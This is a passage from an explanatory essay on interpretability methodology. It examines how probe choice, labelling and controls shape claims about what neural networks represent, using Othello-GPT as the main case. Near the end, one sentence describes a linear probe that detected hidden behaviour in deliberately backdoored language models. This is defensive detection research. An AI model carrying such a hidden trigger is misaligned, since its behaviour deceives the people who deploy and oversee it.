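# Do interpretability findings depend on the chosen probe or basis?

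## What it means to say that a model represents something

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, not only their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its builders choose the form of the arithmetic and the training procedure, but an automatic search sets the millions or billions of constants, and nobody records what each one is for. Researchers therefore have to examine the network to find out what it has learned. They report, for instance, that it represents the position on a game board, or whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

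A claim that a model represents something depends on which property researchers looked for, which inputs they examined, what kind of function they used for the search and how they described the result. With other choices, the same network might have seemed to represent something else, or nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place the heyday of one such search method, probing, between 2016 and 2019, when researchers built a large catalogue of the information that network internals contain. They add that researchers must still be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information.

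### Activations, directions and probes

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or moves in a game), converts each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. In Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, each activation has 512 entries.

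A list of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a *direction* in that space is another list, $w$, of the same length. Multiplying an activation $h$ by $w$ entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number, $w \cdot h$, which grows as $h$ extends further in the direction of $w$. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network supposedly encodes, and researchers usually think of it as a direction for which $w \cdot h$ is high when the property is present and low when it is absent.

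Each of the 512 entries is itself a reading along one of 512 axes. Those axes form a *basis*, a set of directions that serves as coordinates, and infinitely many other bases exist. Rotating the axes gives every activation new entries but leaves the points and the distances between them unchanged. A *subspace*, the set of all vectors that a few directions can build, can also be described by many bases.

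A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, without changing the network. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the right answer, fit the probe on some of the activations and test it on the rest. A linear probe has one direction $w$ per label and picks the label with the largest dot product $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation vector. A nonlinear probe computes several such dot products, replaces the negative ones with zero (an operation called ReLU), and then computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the results. The *probe family* is the class of functions from which the probe is selected in training. A property is *decodable* relative to a family if some probe in that family predicts it.

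Probing observes a model's activations without changing them. In an *intervention*, researchers overwrite part of an activation, run the remaining layers, and compare the result with the model's unmodified output.

### Three claims in one verb

The statement that a network represents some property P can mean that P is decodable, that the network uses P, or that an internal state has P as its content. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

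The claim that a property is decodable from a layer means little unless the probe is restricted. The board in a board game is a function of the moves, so a complex enough probe could compute the board from any layer that preserves the moves, even one that only copies its input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, therefore require the probe to come from a class of simple functions, typically linear ones, that the researcher names in advance. They call the representation *learned* only if no equally simple function can recover the property from the raw input. Other researchers have found that language models hold roughly linear maps of world geography, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of it. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard, it would take more work to show that the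 network learned the map rather than inherited it from the text.

Saying that a model uses P claims more than saying that P is decodable from its activations. Suppose an activation has two parts, and P is decodable from only one of them. If the later layers draw only on the other part, the model doesn't use P. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think this could easily happen, because in a space of hundreds of dimensions some linear function is likely to pick out a simple aspect of the world that plays no part in the computation. Interventions address this worry, though what should count as use is a separate question.

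Philosophers tend to require still more before they say that a state has content. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) list three conditions: the state carries information about P, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can *misrepresent* P. Their example is a small circuit that checks whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One internal variable is 1 when the two faces in the second pair share an expression. If we force that variable to 0 while both faces are smiling, the circuit gives a wrong answer because the variable misrepresents the expressions as different.

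Calling something an error requires a standard of correctness, though, and Geiger and his co-authors point out that this standard comes from the description the researcher has adopted. If a network follows a simple algorithm except on a few inputs, its behavior on those inputs is an error under a description of the algorithm alone, but not under a more complicated description that includes the exceptions.

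### How two teams read the same board

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on an eight-by-eight board. To make a legal move, a player must place a disc so that it traps one or more enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict legal next moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. It saw each game as a string of tokens such as "E3" or "F4", one for each of the 60 squares on which a player can move. The version most relevant here learned from 20 million games of random legal play. It has eight layers and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), 25.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its top prediction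 was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing the games does not explain this, because a copy trained without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible play, still erred only 0.02% of the time.

They then tested whether the activations encoded the state of the board. For each square, they trained a probe to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates between 20.4% and 23.1% depending on the layer. The same probes had error rates of 26.7% to 28.9% on a network with random, untrained weights, so training the network seemed to have improved their accuracy very little. A nonlinear probe with one intermediate step did far better. Its error rate fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, but stayed above 25% on the random network.

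The comparison with random weights tests whether the probe, rather than the network, computed the board, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises in retelling the case. If the probe had computed the board by itself, it should have done just as well on random weights, but it did worse. The control doesn't rule out that the network does most of the computation and the probe does the last step, which turned out to be close to the truth.

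Li and his co-authors also intervened on the network. They chose one square in a position and adjusted the activation by gradient descent (many small steps, each in the direction that most changes the probe's output) until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, since those layers otherwise draw on unaltered information. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each move wrongly included or omitted. The average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the intervention, on 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play, and 0.06 against 2.59 on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. They concluded that the network has a representation of the board, that its predictions depend on it, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

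A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reanalyzed the same weights with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Black moves at odd steps and white at even ones, so a black disc is "mine" at step 11 and "yours" at step 12, even if the square hasn't changed. With these labels, a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate.

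| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy, Li and colleagues | Best accuracy, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| black / white / empty | linear | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| black / white / empty | nonlinear | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| mine / yours / empty | linear | not tried | 99.6% |

(The 2022 paper reports error rates; the table converts them.)

The new probe also allowed a simpler intervention. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activation at every layer instead of running gradient descent. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.723 with no intervention. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors.

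The model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, provided evidence besides the probe. At each step, some heads attended only to moves by the player whose turn it was, and others only to the opponent's. We would expect this pattern from a computation organised around "mine" and "yours", but have little reason to expect it from one organised around black and white.

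The network's representation of the board does not account for everything it does. From about move 30, the network often settled on the right set of legal moves before the layer where the probe could recover the whole board. The probe's accuracy also fell late in the game. Nanda and his co-authors suspect that the network can find legal moves in simpler ways once most squares are full. But interventions on late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network does use the board there. When the probe fails late in the game, the network may be representing the board incorrectly, or it may not be representing a complete board at all.

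### The arithmetic of turn and colour

Some simple algebra explains both teams' results. Let $s$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc. Let $c$ be the disc's colour, $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white.

| To move | Disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| black, $s=+1$ | mine, $m=+1$ | black, $c=+1$ |
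| black, $s=+1$ | yours, $m=-1$ | white, $c=-1$ |
| white, $s=-1$ | mine, $m=+1$ | white, $c=-1$ |
| white, $s=-1$ | yours, $m=-1$ | black, $c=+1$ |

In every row, $c = s \cdot m$. Now imagine an idealised network that stores $s$ along one direction and $m$ along another. A linear probe for colour can compute only $as + bm + d$ for some constants $a$, $b$ and $d$, and it needs a positive result for black and a negative one for white. The two black rows require $a + b + d > 0$ and $-a - b + d > 0$. Add them, and $d$ must be positive. The two white rows require $a - b + d < 0$ and $-a + b + d < 0$. Add those, and $d$ must be negative. So no choice of constants works. (Logicians know this as the problem of "exclusive or".)

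If the four rows are equally common, colour has no correlation with $s$ or with $m$, so the best linear estimate of $c$ is zero, which is no better than a coin toss. This accounts for the size of the error in the real experiments. Whether a square is occupied is easy to determine. Li and his co-authors note that it is a linear function of the moves, because a square that has received a disc never becomes empty again. They also report that always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every occupied square but picked its colour at random would then score 53% plus half of 47%, or 76.5%. The linear black-and-white probes scored 75.0% in one paper and 79.6% in the other.

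*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) generalizes this calculation. A probe score means little without a *floor*, which is what some simple part of the input predicts by itself, and a *ceiling*, which is what the whole input can predict. The useful figure is the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers. Garg applies this measure to four well-known probing studies, including one on Othello, and finds that some of their claims hold up while the input alone largely accounts for others. The linear black-and-white probe's 75% accuracy on three labels is slightly below the 76.5% worked out above, which can serve as a rough floor, so it does not count as even partial success.

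A nonlinear probe escapes the difficulty because it can multiply. For values of $+1$ and $-1$,

$$s \cdot m = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + m) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s - m) - 1,$$

as the four rows confirm: the right-hand side is $2 - 1$ when the signs agree and $0 - 1$ when they differ. Two intermediate units are enough. The probe of 2022 could have had many more, and it could convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white at almost no cost. This is the last step that the random-network control could not detect.

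The algebra does not favour $m$ over $c$ either. Since $s \cdot s = 1$, it is also true that $m = s \cdot c$, so the pairs $(s, m)$ and $(s, c)$ carry the same information. In a network that stored turn and colour along directions, colour would be linearly decodable and "mine" would need a nonlinear probe. The contrast that Nanda and his co-authors found is therefore a fact about the weights of the network they studied, but it shows up only if we first decide that linear probes are the ones that count.

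### What changed while the network stayed fixed

Between 2022 and 2023, the verdict on how Othello-GPT represents the board went from "nonlinear in an essential way" to linear, although the model's weights had not changed. Relabelling the squares is enough to change that verdict, even if the probes stay linear. Changing the probe family while keeping the black-and-white labels is also enough to change the verdict on whether the board is decodable.

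The choice of data can also affect which feature a model appears to represent. Suppose a researcher had collected only positions with black to move. Then $s$ is always $+1$, so colour and "mine" coincide ($c = m$). A linear probe for black and white would succeed, since on those positions it is the same probe that Nanda and his co-authors trained, and the researcher would report a linear representation of colour. On positions with white to move, $c = -m$, and the same probe would label nearly every black disc white and nearly every white disc black.

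The interventions in these papers could not settle which description is right. Within a single position the turn is fixed, so changing a disc from black to white *is* changing it from "mine" to "yours" or back. Both teams altered the same board in the same way, so we should expect similar results (0.12 and 0.10 errors) whichever variable the network stores. A sharper test would alter only the stored turn, because the two descriptions then imply different results for the discs.

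Even so, the task gives a good reason to prefer "mine" and "yours". Which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player to move, not on their colour. If you swap the colours of all the discs and also whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same, so a network can predict them without representing colour. Nanda and his co-authors remark that the encoding looks perfectly sensible in hindsight, but they also describe the danger of projecting our preconceptions. A team that tried only the labels in the rule book would have missed this encoding.

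They also doubt that the matter always has a clear answer, writing that "what constitutes a natural feature may be in the eye of the beholder". Suppose a network that predicts the motion of bodies has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that matters in Newton's law of gravitation.

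Later work has both strengthened and complicated the linear finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. They also found that the models had learned very similar board features, so the original result was evidently not specific to one training run.

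*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. For each square, the researchers trained a linear probe on the activations after layer 5, with 99.4% accuracy. They then removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe scored 33%, which is chance for three labels, and they infer that the representation is unique. The experiment supports uniqueness only among linear representations. A nonlinear probe might still find board information in the remainder, and the earlier history of this network is a reason to check.

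Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, dispute that separate directions are the best account of the board. An ordinary linear probe uses 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels, and treats them as unrelated. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each label, and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix $B$. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is $r_s^\top B f_c$. This probe reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe, and interventions through it leave almost no errors.

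The result largely fits the linear account. Since $B$ depends linearly on the activation, so does every score, and the new probe is a linear probe with an extra constraint. Lee and colleagues can therefore compute the 192 directions from its parameters, and they find that these match the independently trained ones almost perfectly. They also show that the directions share a structure, made up of a system of squares and a system of labels. Ordinary linear probes describe the network correctly but don't reveal this structure.

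The same weights have yielded three representations of the board: a nonlinear one in black and white, a linear one in "mine" and "yours", and one that factors into squares and labels. All three predict held-out positions and support interventions that work. Under every choice of labels, the activations determine the board almost completely, and changing them in the right way changes the predicted moves. But the claim that the representation is nonlinear did not hold once researchers relabelled the discs. For any finding of this kind, researchers therefore need to check which conclusions survive a change of probe, labels, data or coordinates. It is harder to decide whether a conclusion that does not survive was about the network, the researcher's choices, or some relation between them.

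## How the choice of probe decides what is found

Researchers usually train a probe to learn how much information a layer holds about some property. The answer has little to do with what the network learned if "information" is used in its ordinary mathematical sense. Much of the later work on probes tries to address this problem.

### Information that no layer loses

The *entropy* $H(T)$ of a property $T$ is the average number of bits it takes to state its value. $H(T \mid R)$ is the average number it still takes for someone who already knows the activation $R$. The difference is the *mutual information*, also known as Shannon information:

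$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed that the point of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a linguistic property $T$ and a representation $R$, which equals $H(T) - H(T \mid R)$. If a probe gives a probability to each label, its loss on one example is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct label. Its average loss can't fall below $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with a lower average loss gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex it is.

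But the same mathematics makes the estimate uninteresting. A network's activations are a function of the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality they can't carry more information about $T$ than the sentence does. If the network also never gives two sentences the same activations, then the activations determine the sentence, and they can't carry less either. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that this holds for BERT, a transformer then widely used for language processing, and concluded that its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English rather than of BERT, and would return the same number for any other network that gives every sentence different activations, even one with random weights.

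For BERT this was an assumption, though a mild one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of it for the kind of transformer that generates text. A function is *injective* if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. They take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are smooth enough, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing in. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. They then show that after any finite number of gradient descent steps from a random start, the probability of landing in that set is still zero.

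Two prompts can share an activation only if someone engineers it, for instance by giving two words identical input vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions, which they defined as activations within one millionth of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations, using an algorithm called SipIt. It reconstructs a prompt one token at a time by running the network on candidate tokens to find the one that reproduces the recorded activation. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. SipIt needs the activations at every position, and the researchers leave recovery from the last position's activations alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*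 (2026), which studies the same problem for GPT-2, also locates the difficulty in computing the prompt, even though the answer is unique.

The theorem also covers untrained networks. If Othello-GPT meets the theorem's conditions, the activations of an untrained copy determine the moves and therefore the board, even though a nonlinear probe got more than a quarter of the squares wrong on such a copy. The trained and untrained networks would then carry the same amount of Shannon information about the board.

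### Small probes against large ones

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, warned that when activations keep all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. This is the argument for small probes, because their success is easier to attribute to the activations.

The argument for large probes is that a weak probe underestimates how much information the activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues go further and reject the question of whether the activations encode the structure or the probe has learned the task, because mutual information does not distinguish the two. They also doubt that a probe's simplicity is easy to measure. A probe with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough, so limiting the number of layers does little to restrict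 what the probe can represent.

Their own experiments, however, show how hard it is to exclude ease of extraction. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of the sentence. BERT's activations determine the word, so they must contain at least as much information as fastText's vector about anything. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. Yet on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on), the estimate for BERT was lower than for fastText in six of eleven languages, by as much as 4.2% of the total in Turkish. On a harder task, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, the estimate for BERT was higher in every language, but by 12% at most.

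A negative gain is impossible for the quantity Pimentel and colleagues wanted to estimate. They attribute their negative estimates to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data, which means that even their largest probes partly measured how hard the information was to extract. They accept this and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Each proposal below is such a definition or a rough substitute for one.

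### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the probe a second task unrelated to language. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assign each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it keeps in every sentence, so "love" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn this *control task* only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

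They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracy alone does not distinguish these probes. The large one learns arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Narrowing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task and recovers much of the selectivity. Dropout, the method researchers most often used to keep probes simple, did not reliably improve selectivity.

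Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), an ordering several earlier studies had also reported, but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it as a shortcut for predicting part of speech.

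Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorizing. The best possible method for the control task is a lookup table, but much knowledge of a language is also memorized. For example, *love* can be a noun or a verb but never a preposition, and people have to learn such facts word by word. This is a fair objection to choosing the probe with the highest selectivity.

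This argument is weaker against using the control task as a check, because a probe that can learn anything will score well whether or not the network has organised the information.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtains labels by prompting the language model instead of attaching a separate classifier. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the study suggested the opposite. The researchers attribute the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels.

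Selectivity also depends on how the researcher randomizes labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the control shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, which leaves no rule to memorize. On a task about odd and even counts, control probes stayed at chance, between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. Almost any probe that learns something will look selective against such a control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for the same probes, which predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position.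 All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Position therefore can't fully explain their performance, but ruling out other shortcuts would require other controls.

### Charging for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well a probe predicts labels and how much effort that takes. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, but only the sender has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The measure is the number of bits the sender must transmit so that the receiver can reconstruct the labels. A good probe shortens the message, because labels to which it assigns high probability take few bits to send. But the receiver also needs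 the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to describe it.

Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. Their *variational code* pays for the probe directly:

$$L = D(\beta, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_n\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over the probe's weights that both parties agree on in advance, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and $\ell_i$ is the probe's loss on the label $y_i$, in bits. The first term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far training moved the distribution from $\alpha$, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights are drawn from $\beta$. In their *online code*, the sender never transmits the probe. The sender transmits 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, both parties train the same probe on them, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next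 block. They repeat this with growing blocks until the receiver has all the labels. A property that a probe can learn from few examples gets a short code.

On ELMo, with the real and random tags from Hewitt and Liang's setup and a large probe, the variational code gave these results:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors, no context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
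| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probes of different sizes and depths. Accuracy was higher on the random tags or failed to separate the two tasks properly for eight of the probes, while code length ranked the tasks correctly for all ten. This is good evidence that code length is the more stable measure, and using it removes the need to search for a selective probe size.

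Code length and selectivity favour different layers for parts of speech, on the same model and the same collection of text. Code length favours layer 1 (85 kilobits against 103 for layer 2), whereas selectivity favoured layer 2. The two results are compatible. If we subtract the code length for the real tags from the code length for tags assigned to words at random, the difference is 385 kilobits for layer 1 and 509 for layer 2, which favours layer 2 again. Which layer represents parts of speech better therefore depends on whether "better" means encoding the real tags in fewer bits or having a greater contrast between real and random tags.

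The variational code also depends on the choice of $\alpha$, and the online code on the probe's architecture, the training procedure and the block sizes. The two codes mostly agree, as Voita and Titov report, but their figures contain exceptions. For recognising names of people and places, the variational code is shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2 (27 kilobits against 30), but the online code is slightly shorter for layer 2 (26 against 27).

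### Information for a limited reader

Code length still leaves the probe family implicit. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) includes it in the definition of usable information. The paper's motivating example is an encrypted message, which may have high mutual information with an opponent's plans and still be useless to anyone who can't break the code.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors. Write $L_{\text{without}}$ for the lowest average loss that a member of $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve in predicting a property without seeing the activation, and $L_{\text{with}}$ for the lowest it can achieve when it does see the activation. The *$\mathcal{V}$-information* is the drop in loss:

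$$I_{\mathcal{V}} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}.$$

Usable information equals mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, but can be much smaller when $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information about it but low usable information.

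The idealised Othello network, with turn $s$, "mine" $m$ and colour $c = s \cdot m$, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose all four combinations of $s$ and $m$ are equally common. Without the activations, the best prediction of colour is even odds, which gives a loss of one bit. An unrestricted probe can reduce the loss to zero because $s$ and $m$ together determine $c$, so the activations carry one bit of Shannon information about colour.

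If the family is restricted to linear probes, no probe has a lower average loss than the 1 bit from guessing at even odds. A linear probe computes $z = as + bm + d$ and gives black the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so its loss on one combination is $\log_2(1 + e^{-cz})$. Because $cs = m$ and $cm = s$, the average of $cz$ over the four combinations is $a$ times the average of $m$, plus $b$ times the average of $s$, plus $d$ times the average of $c$. Those three averages are zero, so the average of $cz$ is zero whatever the constants. The loss curve is convex (it bends upwards), so the average loss is at least the loss at the average, which is $\log_2(1 + e^0) = 1$ bit.

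If we add a product term to the family, the probe can use $z = k \cdot s \cdot m = kc$. Its loss is then $\log_2(1 + e^{-k})$, which is about 0.01 bits at $k = 5$ and approaches zero as $k$ grows.

| Property to predict from $(s, m)$ | Shannon information | Linear probes | Linear probes plus products |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn, $s$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "mine" or "yours", $m$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
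| colour, $c$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

This also explains how a layer can add usable information. Suppose the next layer multiplies $s$ by $m$ and stores the result along a new direction. The Shannon information about colour stays at one bit, but the linear $\mathcal{V}$-information rises from zero to one. The data-processing inequality holds for Shannon information because an unrestricted predictor can carry out the layer's computation on the original activations. A linear probe can't multiply, so it can predict colour only after the layer has done the multiplication. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decryption likewise adds no Shannon information to a text but makes more of its information usable.

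Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion that probing can't tell us about the network therefore doesn't apply to $\mathcal{V}$-information. A trained and an untrained network can both preserve the input completely and still differ in how much of that information a linear probe can use. However, $\mathcal{V}$-information is undefined until someone specifies $\mathcal{V}$. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* accordingly describes it as "observer-relative".

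### Untrained networks as a control

Another common check randomizes the network instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomizing the labels and randomizing the activations are equivalent controls in information-theoretic terms. In practice, the two can suggest different conclusions. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, which makes training seem to add almost nothing. The probe's selectivity differed more, at 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one.

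Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random matrices. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 91.3% from the word vectors alone, 95.7% from the randomized network and 97.8% from the first trained layer. Mixing in context, even with random weights, therefore accounted for most of the improvement over the word vectors. Code length separated the trained and randomized networks more clearly than accuracy did in most tasks. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, however, the variational code was slightly shorter for the randomized second layer than for the trained one (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained layer (55 against 65).

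Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, study nine image-recognition networks. They train a decoder to reconstruct the small patch of input that a layer reads from the layer's output, and score it by the share of variance it recovers. They do this once with the layer's trained weights and once with random ones, and attribute the difference in scores to learning. This difference varies across architectures.

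They also repeated part of the comparison with larger, nonlinear decoders. In layers that compress their input, larger decoders kept recovering more, so the scores are only lower bounds. But the comparison between trained and random weights was far less sensitive to the decoder than the scores were. In 18 of 20 cases, the difference had the same sign with the linear decoder as with the largest one.

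A random-weights baseline can also be built in several ways. Spiridonov and colleagues built hybrids by copying one property of the trained weights onto a random layer. Copying the directions the weights respond to (their singular vectors) raised recovery in 11 of 13 models, while copying how strongly the weights scale those directions tended to lower it. The measured effect of training therefore depends on which of its effects the baseline already includes.

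### When the same probe gives different answers

Even with the probe family and control fixed, results can change between runs. In Voita and Titov's experiments, accuracy was 97.48% on ELMo's first layer and 97.31% on its second with one random seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. Changing the seed reversed the ranking of the layers. The layers' code lengths, however, stayed well apart across five seeds.

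*Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (Huang, 2025) gives a condition for when to expect such trouble. Huang's probe uses only the few directions along which activations vary most, and a researcher has to estimate these from a limited sample. If the error in the estimate is smaller than the gap in variation between the last direction kept and the first one dropped, the estimated subspace stays close to the true one. The number of examples required grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many.

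In simulations with 100 to 1,000 examples, Huang found that reliability changed sharply at around 500. All the data were synthetic, so this is weak evidence about real networks. The calculation that selects the directions also does not use the labels. It applies to properties that lie along directions of large variation, but a network could easily store something important along a direction of small variation.

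### Why no family is the correct one

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) tries to remove the probe by sorting a video model's activations into eight clusters without labels. Liu finds that different kinds of action fall into the clusters in different proportions, though the mutual information is small, between 0.036 and 0.117 bits out of a possible 3. Liu attributes this structure entirely to the video model because it stays frozen throughout. But ordinary probes also leave the network frozen and can still contribute to what is found. Liu concedes that the number of clusters and the clustering method introduce their own biases.

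Three checks help researchers reject bad inferences from a probe's high accuracy, and none requires assuming that one probe is the correct one. A control task can show that a probe would also have scored well on arbitrary labels. An untrained network can show that the architecture and the input account for most of a score. Code length separates properties that a probe learns easily from those it has to memorize.

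To pick out a single correct family, they would need a stopping point. Start with linear probes, then allow products of two entries, then products of three, and so on up to all functions. As long as every family can also make any constant prediction, $\mathcal{V}$-information can only stay the same or rise at each step, and at the end it equals the Shannon information, which for an injective network is whatever the input contains. Nothing in the activations marks the step at which reading turns into computing. Description length replaces the sharp boundary with a price, but researchers still have to set the prices. (The same trade-off returns when they use flexible maps to match activations to the variables of an algorithm.)

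Sometimes the choice makes little difference. In one comparison in *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe scored .961 and a nonlinear one .969. In another, the linear probe scored only .560 and the nonlinear one .525. Failure with both kinds of probe is more informative than failure with a linear probe alone, although a larger probe might still succeed.

When the choice of probe matters, the purpose of the study has to justify it. Barez and colleagues recommend the least expressive probe that works, together with control tasks and repeated runs on different seeds and data splits. This is sensible protection against false positives, but a researcher who followed it and labelled the squares black and white would have missed the board in Othello-GPT. They also describe a linear detector that almost perfectly identified the hidden behaviour of deliberately backdoored language models. A researcher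 who only wants to detect such behaviour can use any probe family that keeps working on new inputs. A claim about how the network computes requires a probe family that resembles what the network can do with its activations, and a probe's accuracy does not measure that resemblance.

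## How the choice of basis changes the description

A linear probe measures an activation along a direction, and its output stays the same whichever axes a researcher uses to write that direction down. Other findings depend on the axes. For example, the finding that coordinate 1423 is large on almost every token concerns one particular axis. Whether two features are orthogonal depends on the angle between them, which only some changes of coordinates preserve.

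Researchers can describe a network's recorded activations in new coordinates. They can often also build a second network with different weights that produces the transformed activations directly and gives the same outputs as the original. When this is possible, the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the original axes to the new ones.

### Rotating a transformer

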